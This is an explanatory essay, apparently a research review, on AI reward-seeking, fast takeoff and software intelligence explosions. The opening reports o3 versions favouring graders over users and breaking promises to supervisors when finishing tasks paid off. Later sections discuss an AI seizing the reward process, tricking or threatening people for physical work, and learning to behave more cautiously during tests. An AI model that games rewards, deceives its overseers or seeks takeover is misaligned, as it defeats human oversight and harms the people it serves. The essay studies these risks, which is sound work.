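They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and on short coding tasks it identified that party every time. They then applied it to o3 across 14 coding tests, where later versions favoured the grader over users and developers more than earlier versions did. Behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and finishing a coding task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks, but only 9% of the time after learning that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before the late version had seen any documents, its rate was already close to 87%, so the larger change was the fall to 9%. This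 suggests that the late version was honest mainly when it expected honesty to earn reward.

The takeover concern is what such a model would do without effective oversight. Højmark and colleagues warn that it might stop behaving well once graders are absent or have lost their influence, and that in an extreme case it might try to seize control of the reward process. That last step is speculative, and a model that seeks a high score only on the task in front of it would have little use for power over humanity.

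The evidence comes from one training run, mostly on coding tasks, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. The researchers studied versions without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported a failed attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning for the effect to appear, or the effect may depend on OpenAI's methods.

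Neither experiment tested whether training on more varied tasks causes reward-seeking, since both compared earlier and later versions of a model rather than models with narrow and broad training. Researchers could test this by training some copies of a model on ten kinds of task and others on 1,000, using the same total computation for each copy, and then giving every copy the opposite-beliefs test.

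Even if variety matters, more efficient learning might not remove the problem. Højmark and colleagues expect models that understand their own situation better to discover reward-seeking more readily, even with the same amount of reinforcement learning. A faster learner might need only a few tasks to work out what its graders reward.

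## Whether a far more efficient learner would make takeover sudden

A system that needs vast amounts of practice is poorly equipped to attempt a sudden takeover against people who fight back, but one that learned anything as readily as a person, and much faster, would be better equipped. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that somebody will eventually build such a system, and that it will go from obscurity to *superintelligence* in two years or less. He uses the term to mean a system that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

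His argument has four premises. The human brain shows that a far more efficient learner is possible. Such a learner would need little data and modest hardware. Once it did anything impressive, it would need very little further research to become superhuman. And it would arrive in a world that had not prepared for it. Byrnes doesn't expect language models to get there, whatever developers add to them, and he reckons that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance disagree with him. His estimates are mostly guesses, but they are specific:

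| Quantity | Byrnes's estimate in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Time until the new kind of learner arrives | Probably 5 to 25 years |
| Hardware to train it to human level | About one gaming graphics card, though developers would probably use ten H100s or so |
| Training computation | 1,000 times less than for language models in 2022 |
| Length of a training run | A couple of weeks |
| Research needed to get from "impressive" to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
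| Time from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence | 0 to 2 years |

### The brain as an existence proof

The design of the human brain fits in a small genome, and evolution changed it little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. People with that brain invented farming, science and rockets, which had nothing to do with life on the savannah. Byrnes concludes from this that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. He thinks it is mainly in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he believes runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings.

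He points out that 8 billion people share roughly one brain design, and that a person who wants to do industrial design can simply learn it, without anyone running a research project to adapt the brain to the job. By the same logic, neither developers nor other AI systems would have to adapt a brain-like AI to each new kind of work.

The brain proves that such a learner can exist, but not that engineers will find it soon or that its core is simple. One objection is that, given the money at stake, someone would already have found a much better method if it existed. Byrnes answers that people sometimes miss good ideas for a long time, such as wheels on suitcases. He also cited the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize, and argued that a proof can be hard to find without being intricate. Levent Alpöge has since proved it with Claude's help. This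 weakens Byrnes's expectation that language models will assist the search for a better learner only as ordinary research tools do.

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds the gap between people and machines more reassuring. According to Knoche's essay on that gap, Bouchard thinks general AI is far off because nobody knows how to close the gap. Byrnes replied that this is compatible with his own view, since both of them think current methods lack something fundamental. But Byrnes is more worried, and thinks that even a 25-year wait would call for urgent preparation now.

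Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog post, puts a rough number on the wait. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. If the last breakthrough of a given size came $a$ years ago, the chance of another within $t$ years is

$$\frac{t}{a+t}$$

The Transformer is nine years old. A rule based only on that age gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. If we count from 2010 instead, as the start of modern deep learning, the rule gives a 25% chance within about five years. These aren't serious forecasts, because the rule ignores everything else we know about the problem, but they do show that the claim that we need a new paradigm is a poor reason to assume decades of safety.

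### How much computation it would need

GPT-4's training took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, mostly in 2022, so a thousandfold reduction would bring the requirement down to $2 \times 10^{22}$. At 40% of their maximum speed, ten H100s would need

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{22}}{10 \times 0.4 \times 10^{15}} = 5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds}$$

or about two months. A gaming card that does $10^{14}$ useful operations a second would need over six years. Byrnes expects a couple of weeks on the ten H100s and "many months" on the single card, so his figures fit together only if the learner needs several times less computation still. Ten H100s for two weeks would cost about 10,000 dollars at the rental price that the nanochat project paid.

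Samuel Knoche thinks this is far too low. Most known ways to learn more from each example use extra computation, as the experiments with fixed amounts of text showed. In one exception Knoche gives, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 160 million tokens of artificial grid patterns before any text, and it then learned from text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. Knoche expects such easy gains to run out, and concludes that training a general AI would probably take at least a thousand times more computation than the best gaming card could supply.

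Byrnes replies that he bases his estimate mainly on how much computing he thinks the brain does, and only slightly on how little data it needs. He also thinks world models and repeated passes over data explain little of why people learn so efficiently, because mental practice takes time away from experience. A person replaying a chess game in their head takes in little that is new, whereas an artificial agent can run thousands of imagined games for each real one. When a reader asked whether the brain might run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, he said he didn't find that plausible.

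Knoche describes the known methods well, but Byrnes is predicting an unknown one. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers shows that a new design can greatly reduce the computation needed. Neither Knoche nor Byrnes has a reliable measure of how much computation the brain does. Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* put a human lifetime at roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, 15 times the $2 \times 10^{22}$ above, and estimated that a run of that size cost about 200,000 dollars in 2025.

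The disagreement matters less to whether a takeover would be sudden than it seems to. A thousand gaming cards can do about as much computation as 250 H100s, which a leading developer could easily spare. If Knoche's minimum is roughly right, the new learner would need more computation than a hobbyist has, but it could still improve very quickly inside a large company. Computation would slow the jump only if the amount required were far above his minimum.

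### From unimpressive to superhuman

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed of a takeoff in 2014 with an informal equation:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Many forecasters who expect a fast takeoff think AI systems will rapidly increase optimisation power by doing research. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low, so he expects a sharp jump in capability even if AI systems do none of the research.

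Byrnes thinks so because of how brains learn. A language model becomes useful quickly by imitating human text, but it is unclear how far imitation can take it beyond what people already know. A brain-like learner would have to build its own understanding. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's system that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took little more. He thinks any obstacle that could keep a brain-like learner from becoming superhuman would also keep it from being useful at all. Once it could do useful intellectual work, its developers could make it larger, run it faster and make many copies.

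Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress. He says a 30-page guide could explain much of how language models work, yet they took years to develop. He expects developers to build weak versions of any new learner first, on very large computer clusters, and to combine them with language models. He also expects developers to train a system that automates big parts of AI research, on a much larger cluster, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

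He also reads AlphaZero differently. By his rough estimate, each tenfold increase in computation raised its level by 2 to 4 standard deviations on the scale of human Go players. Suppose a skilled player is 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman one is 7.5. If each tenfold increase adds $s$ standard deviations, the extra computation needed is

$$10^{\,5.5/s}$$

Greenblatt estimates this at a factor of 30 to 300 for AlphaZero. For AI systems that are beginning to match the best people, he expects $s$ to be about 1.2, which gives a factor of 38,000.

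He guesses that two years of overall AI progress is worth about 400 times as much effective compute, or 20-fold a year. At that rate, a 300-fold increase would take just under two years, which is within Byrnes's range, and a 38,000-fold increase would take three and a half. But the third premise depends heavily on the second. If the first impressive version ran on ten chips, its developer could increase the computation 300-fold almost at once by renting 3,000, which would not be possible if it already filled the largest cluster available.

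Byrnes accepts that early versions will work badly, and argues that nobody will find them impressive, because language models will already do everything these versions can do. He also doubts that adding imitation would help. When Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she learns by asking what he means, and a module that made her repeat his words would get in the way. Greenblatt replies that the new system only has to benefit from human data somehow, not copy people word for word. That seems right, since even on Byrnes's account people learn a great deal from one another.

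In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes leaves open whether a language model could learn indefinitely if a separate program kept collecting data and updating its parameters. If that worked even moderately well, developers could approach the new kind of learner in stages.

Another argument for gradual progress is that evolution works by small changes, which usually each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm probably contains many separate improvements. A commenter imagines twenty, and suggests that the first few might produce a general AI that is very expensive or can do only unskilled work. Another reader answers that engineers may not find the improvements in the order evolution did, so they may have nothing that works until they find the last one, like someone copying a modern steam engine piece by piece.

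Greenblatt, a leading critic of the argument, doesn't treat the chance of a large jump as negligible. He puts a 3% chance on a small team with fewer than 32 H100s going from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group builds powerful AI. This event is much narrower than Byrnes's scenario, which allows up to two years. A fairer comparison is a sudden advance worth at least two years of normal progress. Greenblatt gives that a 10% chance of happening before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance of happening at any point before extreme superintelligence.

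### Quick ceilings or thousands of small steps

How long a new learner would stay mediocre depends on which side is right in an older dispute about machine learning, which Byrnes describes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. One side thinks researchers soon come close to the best efficiency a given kind of method allows with the data and hardware they have. The other thinks a very large number of small improvements remain, which take thousands of person-years to find and together improve efficiency by orders of magnitude.

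Byrnes loosely associates the first view with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In 2018 Christiano found it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990 could nearly match the machine learning of 2017 within three years if they had 2017's hardware, data and software tools. Christiano is better known for predicting a gradual takeoff, and Byrnes reaches the opposite conclusion because he makes an exception for new paradigms, which he thinks can be very hard to find.

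He therefore sees slow progress in language models as support for a sudden jump later. He estimates that better learning algorithms have improved efficiency only about 10-fold since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. If researchers got most of the Transformer's benefits soon after adopting it, the next kind of learner should also approach its best form soon after it first works, without a long series of improvements.

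But a small number of improvements could also mean that the remaining ones are hard to find, so a new learner might stay mediocre for years. As a mild example, developers followed the wrong rule for two years before the Chinchilla correction. Byrnes replies that the error mattered little until training runs became very large, and that researchers then found it quickly. That is a fair answer for language models, but a new learner might also have flaws that appear only at scale.

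Other fields fit the theory less well. The computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in the seven years after it appeared. Atari agents are a closer comparison, because they learn from experience, as Byrnes expects the new systems to do. Between 2015 and 2021, the amount of play they needed fell about 500-fold through a series of methods from different teams. Part of that saving came from extra computation. The teams were also small, so the total research effort may have been modest. Still, the first agent that impressed people needed far more play than the most efficient later one.

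Byrnes calls the language-model analogy weak evidence, but he thinks two differences strengthen his case. The new learner wouldn't depend on training data, so it wouldn't need years of work to improve that data, and its small training runs would allow much faster experiments. He has to assume both differences, though, because he can't establish them from the history of language models. A reader of his post drew the opposite lesson from that history, arguing that if few algorithmic gains are available, automated researchers may soon run out of them, and progress will have to wait for more hardware.

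### An unprepared world

Byrnes expects superintelligence to appear before developers have released any earlier version of the new learner. Those versions would be worse than language models, so customers would have little reason to want them. Training would cost so little that the developers wouldn't need early revenue, and their engineers would achieve more by improving the system than by turning it into a product.

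Existing AI systems might still make the world harder to take over. Christiano suggested that well-behaved AI could use up the "free energy" a hostile system would need, meaning untaken opportunities such as insecure computers and unclaimed profits. Byrnes answers that more competent systems can exploit more opportunities, so a network that is safe from every current system may be easy for a superintelligence to enter. He thinks that even if capability rose in five steps rather than one, at least one step would open up enough new opportunities for a single system to overpower all the earlier ones.

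Whether a far more efficient learner would make takeover sudden depends on how large the steps in capability are. Better language models can fix more weaknesses before such a learner arrives, which leaves it less to exploit. But they also raise the standard for what people find impressive, so the new learner could come closer to superintelligence before anyone took notice.

Superhuman ability doesn't immediately give a system control. One commenter points out that chips need electricity and power stations need people to maintain them. The commenter also expects any technology that could replace long supply chains to take at least a year of real-world experiments. Byrnes replies that an AI could hire, trick or threaten people into doing physical work. He thinks that even without people, one highly capable AI with a solar-powered chip and two remote-controlled robots could scavenge parts and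 slowly rebuild. The commenter accepts this but expects the rebuilding to be painfully slow. Capability could therefore jump within weeks while a takeover took much longer, and people could still respond if they noticed in time.

### Testing a system that keeps learning

Developers normally finish training a language model and fix its parameters before testing it, so the test results apply to the model they release. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to keep learning, so it might fail to understand something during a test and work it out a month later. Tests of its current abilities would therefore miss much of what makes it dangerous.

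Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users. Some are security researchers who discuss software flaws for good reasons, and the assistant gets better at exploiting flaws. Others object when it refuses a request, and most of them turn out to be honest, so it learns to refuse less often. It might also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them. No attacker is involved, but after six months the test results no longer apply to the system people are using. New learning could also overwrite safety training, since the same parameters store both.

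Rohan Subramani and Rauno Arike discuss a related problem in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026). Developers can currently apply safety measures after a model has gained its abilities. If the model keeps learning, its users and its work continue to influence it after those measures are applied. Testers would also struggle to reproduce months of accumulated experience before release. The danger is smaller if the system stores what it learns as readable text, which people can inspect and delete, and greater if it changes its parameters without limit.

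Greater data efficiency gives developers fewer chances to test a dangerous skill while it develops. Suppose a system gets 100 hours of relevant experience a day and its developer tests it every month. If the skill takes 100,000 hours to learn, the developer can run about 30 tests while it develops. If it takes 100 hours, the system can acquire it the day after a test, almost a month before the next one.

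More frequent checks would help only if they were accurate. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) examined agents that write lasting lessons for themselves from experience. Checks made when choosing an update agreed with results on new tasks only about 56% of the time. Rejecting more updates reduced visible failures but didn't make the checks better at telling good updates from bad ones.

The Oxford group suggests limiting how far a system may drift from the tested version before it must be tested again. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* proposes giving systems different experiences in a closed environment and trying to predict how their behaviour will develop. If a system became superhuman before its first release, as Byrnes expects, neither approach would help much unless the developer also used it during training.

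### Observations that would favour each side

Byrnes and Greenblatt expect different things to happen before superintelligence arrives:

| What to watch | If Byrnes is right | If Greenblatt is right |
|---|---|---|
| First impressive results from a new kind of learner | A small team gets them on a few chips | They take a very large cluster |
| Combining the new learner with language models | It adds little | It improves them in stages |
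| Work that people do now | Catastrophe or utopia comes before mass job losses | AI takes over much of it first |
| Time from first impressive results to superintelligence | Under two years, perhaps weeks | Probably longer, with useful weaker versions along the way |

Greenblatt argues that people who expected gradual AI progress had reason to expect huge early investment, while people who expected a sudden jump from obscurity did not. He counts the investment since then as about two-to-one evidence for the gradual view. That would move someone who was 90% sure of a sudden jump to about 82%, so it should persuade only people who were already unsure.

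Language models have also gone further than Byrnes expected. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), he said he had stopped predicting a "plateau" and was probably surprised by what the models could do. He still thought they would struggle more the further a task was from their training data. He said they could solve practically any new Olympiad mathematics problem because they had seen so many similar ones. Claude had no published proof of the Riemann hypothesis to learn from, so the proof it found with Alpöge counts against the broadest version of his claim. It doesn't settle his narrower claim that a language model can't keep building new ideas on its own earlier ideas for months or years unless its parameters change.

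Byrnes illustrates that claim with a thought experiment. Millions of people, over thousands of years and with no outside help, invented language, science and the modern economy. He doubts that millions of language models in a sealed box, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data, would do anything similar.

Nobody can run that experiment, but smaller ones are possible. Byrnes says that children who grow up without a grammatical language can create one together, as deaf children in Nicaragua did. If copies of a small artificial learner created one in a simulated world, without any human language in their training, that would be early evidence for the kind of learner he describes. Good scores on puzzles would be much weaker evidence. A commenter on *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* noted in 2025 that one new design did suspiciously well on certain puzzles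 but had shown no results in language, mathematics or coding.

Researchers could test the gradual view by having a language model work for months in a newly invented field of mathematics, with and without updates to its parameters. If the updated version kept building on its own results, and each better updating method took it a little further, Greenblatt's gradual path would look much more likely. If both versions stalled at the same point, that would support Byrnes's claim that language models lack something essential.

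## Whether efficiency gains could drive runaway AI research

Language models might cause a sudden rise in AI power by doing AI research, without the new kind of learner that Byrnes expects. If they find ways to get more from each unit of computation, their developers can run more or better copies on the same chips, and those copies can look for further improvements. In a software intelligence explosion, this loop keeps speeding up without added hardware.

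The loop speeds up only if new efficiency adds research capacity faster than discoveries get harder to make.

### The parameter r

Forecasters use a number, $r$, for how many times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Cumulative research is all the work done on the problem so far. If $r$ is 1, doubling it doubles efficiency, and if $r$ is 2, doubling it quadruples efficiency.

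Suppose AI systems do all the research, and the copies that fit on the available chips need 12 months to double the total. We can call that one round. Each new round takes twice as much work as the round before it, but the workforce has grown by a factor of $2^r$. For simplicity, let the workforce grow only at the end of a round. Each round then lasts

$$\frac{2}{2^r} = 2^{1-r}$$

times as long as its predecessor.

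| Round | Length if r = 0.7 | Total efficiency gain | Length if r = 1.4 | Total efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 1.6-fold | 12 months | 2.6-fold |
| 2 | 14.8 months | 2.6-fold | 9.1 months | 7.0-fold |
| 3 | 18.2 months | 4.3-fold | 6.9 months | 18-fold |

With $r$ at 0.7, efficiency keeps improving, but each round takes longer than the last. With $r$ at 1.4, each round is shorter, and infinitely many would fit into about four years. That can't happen, because software efficiency must have some limit. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), treat the distance to that limit as one of the main unknowns, along with $r$ itself, the initial speed-up from automation, and how much researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts.

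### Eth and Davidson's case

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made a well-known case for an explosion in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI systems have fully automated AI research, and then ask whether $r$ is above 1. Nobody can observe that future, so they estimate $r$ from the past by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency triples each year while effort grows 2.4-fold, for example, then

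$$r = \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 2.4} \approx 1.25$$

According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Eth and Davidson's range is 1 to 4. Other central estimates run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, and the ranges for chess and computer vision include values above and below 1. On this evidence, an explosion and a loop that gradually slows are both plausible.

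### Two corrections

Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's newsletter that these estimates need two corrections, one that raises $r$ and one that lowers it. First, they assume required compute falls only 3-fold a year, while Ho's best guess is 10-fold. If effort still grows 2.4-fold a year, the 10-fold figure raises $r$ from 1.25 to about 2.6. Ho expects $r$ to increase several-fold, but this simple calculation only doubles it because $r$ is a ratio of growth rates.

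The other correction lowers $r$. Some of the gains attributed to research may have come from larger training runs, as the experiments comparing LSTMs with Transformers suggest. During an explosion the hardware stays fixed, so that source of progress would largely disappear. If half of past progress depended on growing compute, the 2.6 falls to 1.3, and the original 1.25 falls to about 0.6.

Some scale-dependent inventions would still be useful if hardware were fixed. Leading developers can already carry out enormous training runs, so a new design that excels at that scale would help immediately. But old inventions would stop producing the additional gains that come each year as runs get larger.

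Finding such designs could still take a lot of computation. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, says many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Automated researchers would have to test their ideas in large runs, which would leave fewer chips for running the researchers.

Ho thinks that automated research would speed up progress, but that limited compute will probably prevent the most extreme outcomes. He still gives about a 15% chance that software efficiency will improve 100,000-fold in a year.

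### Why capability and efficiency both matter

Using a single $r$ also implicitly assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, which is questionable. Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the governance research organisation GovAI, points out that if this were true, some number of first-year computing students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, he instead models research as many different tasks.

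In this model, *capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computation used to run models, not to train them. Doing a task better also counts as efficiency, because Tadepalli treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a task.

If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. Let $\alpha$ be the share of tasks AI can do, and let $\sigma$ measure how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output can be at most

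$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

times what the human staff could produce alone. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for $\sigma$, AI that can do half the tasks raises output at most 6-fold, and AI that can do 90% of them raises it at most about 370-fold.

If only capability improves, chips become the bottleneck. AI systems can do more and more of the tasks, but the same amount of AI labour has to cover them all, while new ideas keep getting harder to find. An explosion therefore needs the returns on capability and the returns on efficiency to each be above 1 at the same time.

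Efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff at leading companies:

$$r_E = \frac{0.92}{0.86} \approx 1.07$$

These are continuous rates, equivalent to efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year and staff growing 2.4-fold.

Capability returns are harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses the *time horizon* published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous rate of 1.93 a year. The calculation is

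$$r_C = \frac{1.31 \times 0.458 \times 1.93}{(1-0.61) \times 0.86} \approx 3.45$$

where 0.458 is the share of the growth due to software rather than training compute. The 1.31 describes how research work is spread between short and long tasks. It implies that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

The 95% interval is 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the simulations, only capability returns in 37%, only efficiency returns in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. He warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

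### How fragile the estimate is

Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty over whether an explosion occurs. The other inputs together account for 24%, and the rest comes from interactions between that rate and the other inputs. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

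The figure of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates, and we can work out the result that each would give alone:

| Evidence on efficiency | Weight | Growth rate a year | Efficiency returns if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models, adjusted for hardware | 1/2 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Pre-training compute for language models | 1/6 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Training compute for image classifiers | 1/6 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
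| Language-model inventions that help equally at every scale | 1/6 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Dropping the last row raises the combined estimate from 1.07 to 1.26. One reason to drop it is that it leaves out inventions like the Transformer, whose gains depend on scale but would still help a developer with a large fixed stock of chips.

How research effort is measured matters at least as much. If experiment compute counts as an input alongside staff, efficiency returns fall to 0.80. If the gains come from the whole field, where research and engineering staff grow only about 23% a year, the returns are above 4. Tadepalli uses the 0.80 estimate as one end of his range but leaves out the estimate above 4, so the uncertainty is wider than his interval.

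Capability returns look safer, although the evidence is limited. The 1.31 comes from just 15 tasks, which took people between four and 18.5 hours. Research projects can last months, and long projects may be harder for AI systems in ways that short, automatically scored tasks don't reveal. However, even the lowest value in Tadepalli's range, 0.52, would give capability returns of about 1.4.

The model leaves out the compute needed for training runs and experiments. This is a serious omission, because even a huge automated workforce might spend most of its time waiting for results. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated that research labour could easily replace compute when they counted all research compute, but could hardly replace it when they assumed that progress depends on experiments at the largest scale.

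Two other omissions could make an explosion more likely than the model implies. In the model, AI never fully automates research, and AI that judges which ideas to pursue far better than any person counts only as a more efficient worker.

### Running out of human-made data

Estimates of $r$ also assume that future improvements will resemble past ones. Many past improvements came from better training data, and people supplied most of it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines possible shortages of three kinds of data: more of what developers already have (*quantity*), better demonstrations of skills the data already covers (*quality*), and examples of skills the data doesn't cover (*coverage*).

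The quantity of training data probably won't be a problem during runaway AI research, because with fixed hardware, a developer can't keep increasing the text in a run unless the models keep shrinking. Forethought reaches the same conclusion by arguing that software progress means reaching the same capability with less computation and less data. But the measured gains are in computation, and developers have often achieved them by training on more text, as with gpt-oss-20b.

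Data quality is a bigger concern. Developers' current ways of improving data, from filtering to expert demonstrations, all rely on skills that people already have. Once AI systems surpass the best people, they will have to produce better examples than any they have seen. They could think about a problem at length and then train on the result, or set problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Reinforcement learning in mathematics shows that this can work, but it is harder than copying an expert and uses scarce computing power.

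The coverage problem is that AI systems will invent techniques nobody has written about. A model understands the Transformer because it has read millions of posts, tutorials and programs that discuss or use it, not just the original paper. If AI systems invent a replacement, no comparable body of writing will exist. They might match human researchers at using existing methods but fall behind at using the ones they invent. Forethought calls the burden of overcoming this a "paradigm tax". AI systems could write their own tutorials and examples, but models often learn less from synthetic text than from human writing.

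### Whether the loop would still accelerate

Forethought argues that these problems would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same amount. For example, if $r$ is 1.4 and each round takes 50% longer, the three rounds last 18, 13.6 and 10.3 months instead of 12, 9.1 and 6.9, so each round is still shorter than the one before.

The argument fails if the handicap grows too quickly, because rounds keep getting shorter only if it grows by a factor of less than $2^{r-1}$ each time. When $r$ is 1.4, the limit is 1.32, so the handicap could grow by 30% each round while rounds still got shorter. At Tadepalli's central estimate of $r$, 1.07, the limit is only 1.05, so growth of 5% each round would stop the acceleration.

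The handicap could easily grow for a while, since each invention makes human writing less relevant. Forethought expects AI systems to overcome it by developing learning methods that need far fewer examples. Yet most known ways to learn more from each example use much more computation, which an explosion can't add. Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear how much the data efficiency of language-model training has improved. It is more hopeful about learning within a prompt, and the leading models' rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 somewhat supports this.

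Better data might also yield steadily smaller returns above human level, which would lower $r$ itself. In Patel and Han's small experiments, data accounted for about two-thirds of the gain on a log scale. Suppose $r$ is 1.4 and two-thirds of it comes from data. If each doubling of research then produces only half as many doublings from better data as before, $r$ falls to 0.93 and the loop slows down. Forethought reasonably replies that data in many areas is already close to the best people can produce. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect may be small.

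So Forethought is probably right that a shortage of data wouldn't stop progress altogether, but its claim about acceleration is less secure. It thinks data problems are unlikely to make an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. It is more concerned about limits on training compute, which it accepts could very plausibly block an explosion.

A lack of data could also delay the start of runaway AI research. Models have plenty of code to learn from, but few records of how good researchers choose their next experiment. If skills learned in reinforcement learning transfer poorly, developers may have to build practice tasks for most parts of AI research before they can automate it.

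### How much AI already contributes

Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic tried to measure automation directly in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). They sorted the company's model research and development into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and had Anthropic's own models rate how far AI had automated it. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Outsiders can't check the figure because the company hasn't published the ratings for individual tasks.

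METR examined the effect on progress in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, using internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to a summary by the website Globaia, Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI and rules out faster growth in training compute as a cause. AI mostly helps human researchers, and can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

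AI progress was already fast during the comparison period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its combined capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024.

Staff productivity is easier to measure, but the results are harder to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with these assumptions. Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic used in a risk report and found that its small sample, coarse questions and framing made it nearly useless for judging the level of risk.

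A gain in staff productivity produces a smaller gain in research progress, because experiments still take time and computation. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of progress. Anthropic's estimate implied they would have to work closer to 40 times as fast. If Anthropic were right, AI assistance would have to become far better to produce runaway research. METR's later finding that the pace had doubled fits Redwood's guess better, unless staff had sped up far more than anyone reported.

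A doubled pace doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, since Anthropic's staff and hardware have kept growing. The key evidence would be a pace that kept rising after that growth stopped. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that existing evidence is too weak to forecast automated AI research, and that it may be hard to detect an explosion in advance or rule one out.

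### Whether AI systems find efficiency gains themselves

The loop also needs AI systems that can discover better methods, not just write code for people who do. METR tested this in July 2026 with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

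METR asked AI agents to improve on a record from March 2026, a training time of about 86 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 on experiments and its own running costs. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, found nothing that held up when METR repeated the measurements. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two newer models' ideas, but thought most of them involved "fiddling with knobs". METR roughly estimates that people need about 16 hours of work, worth around $2,500, for each 1% improvement. The agents therefore spent more than people would have for the same result, although METR thinks a better set-up would lower the agents' costs.

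The contest also offers a small check on $r$. That 16-hour figure stayed about the same while training time halved. By April 2026, contestants had put in a total of roughly 1,650 hours. If the hours needed per improvement stay constant, the most recent doubling of that total gave only about 0.75 doublings of speed, but the next would give about 1.5, raising $r$ above 1. METR doubts that the hours per improvement would stay constant for that long. The total also leaves out the published research that contestants drew on, so these figures only show how much $r$ depends on whether improvements get harder to find.

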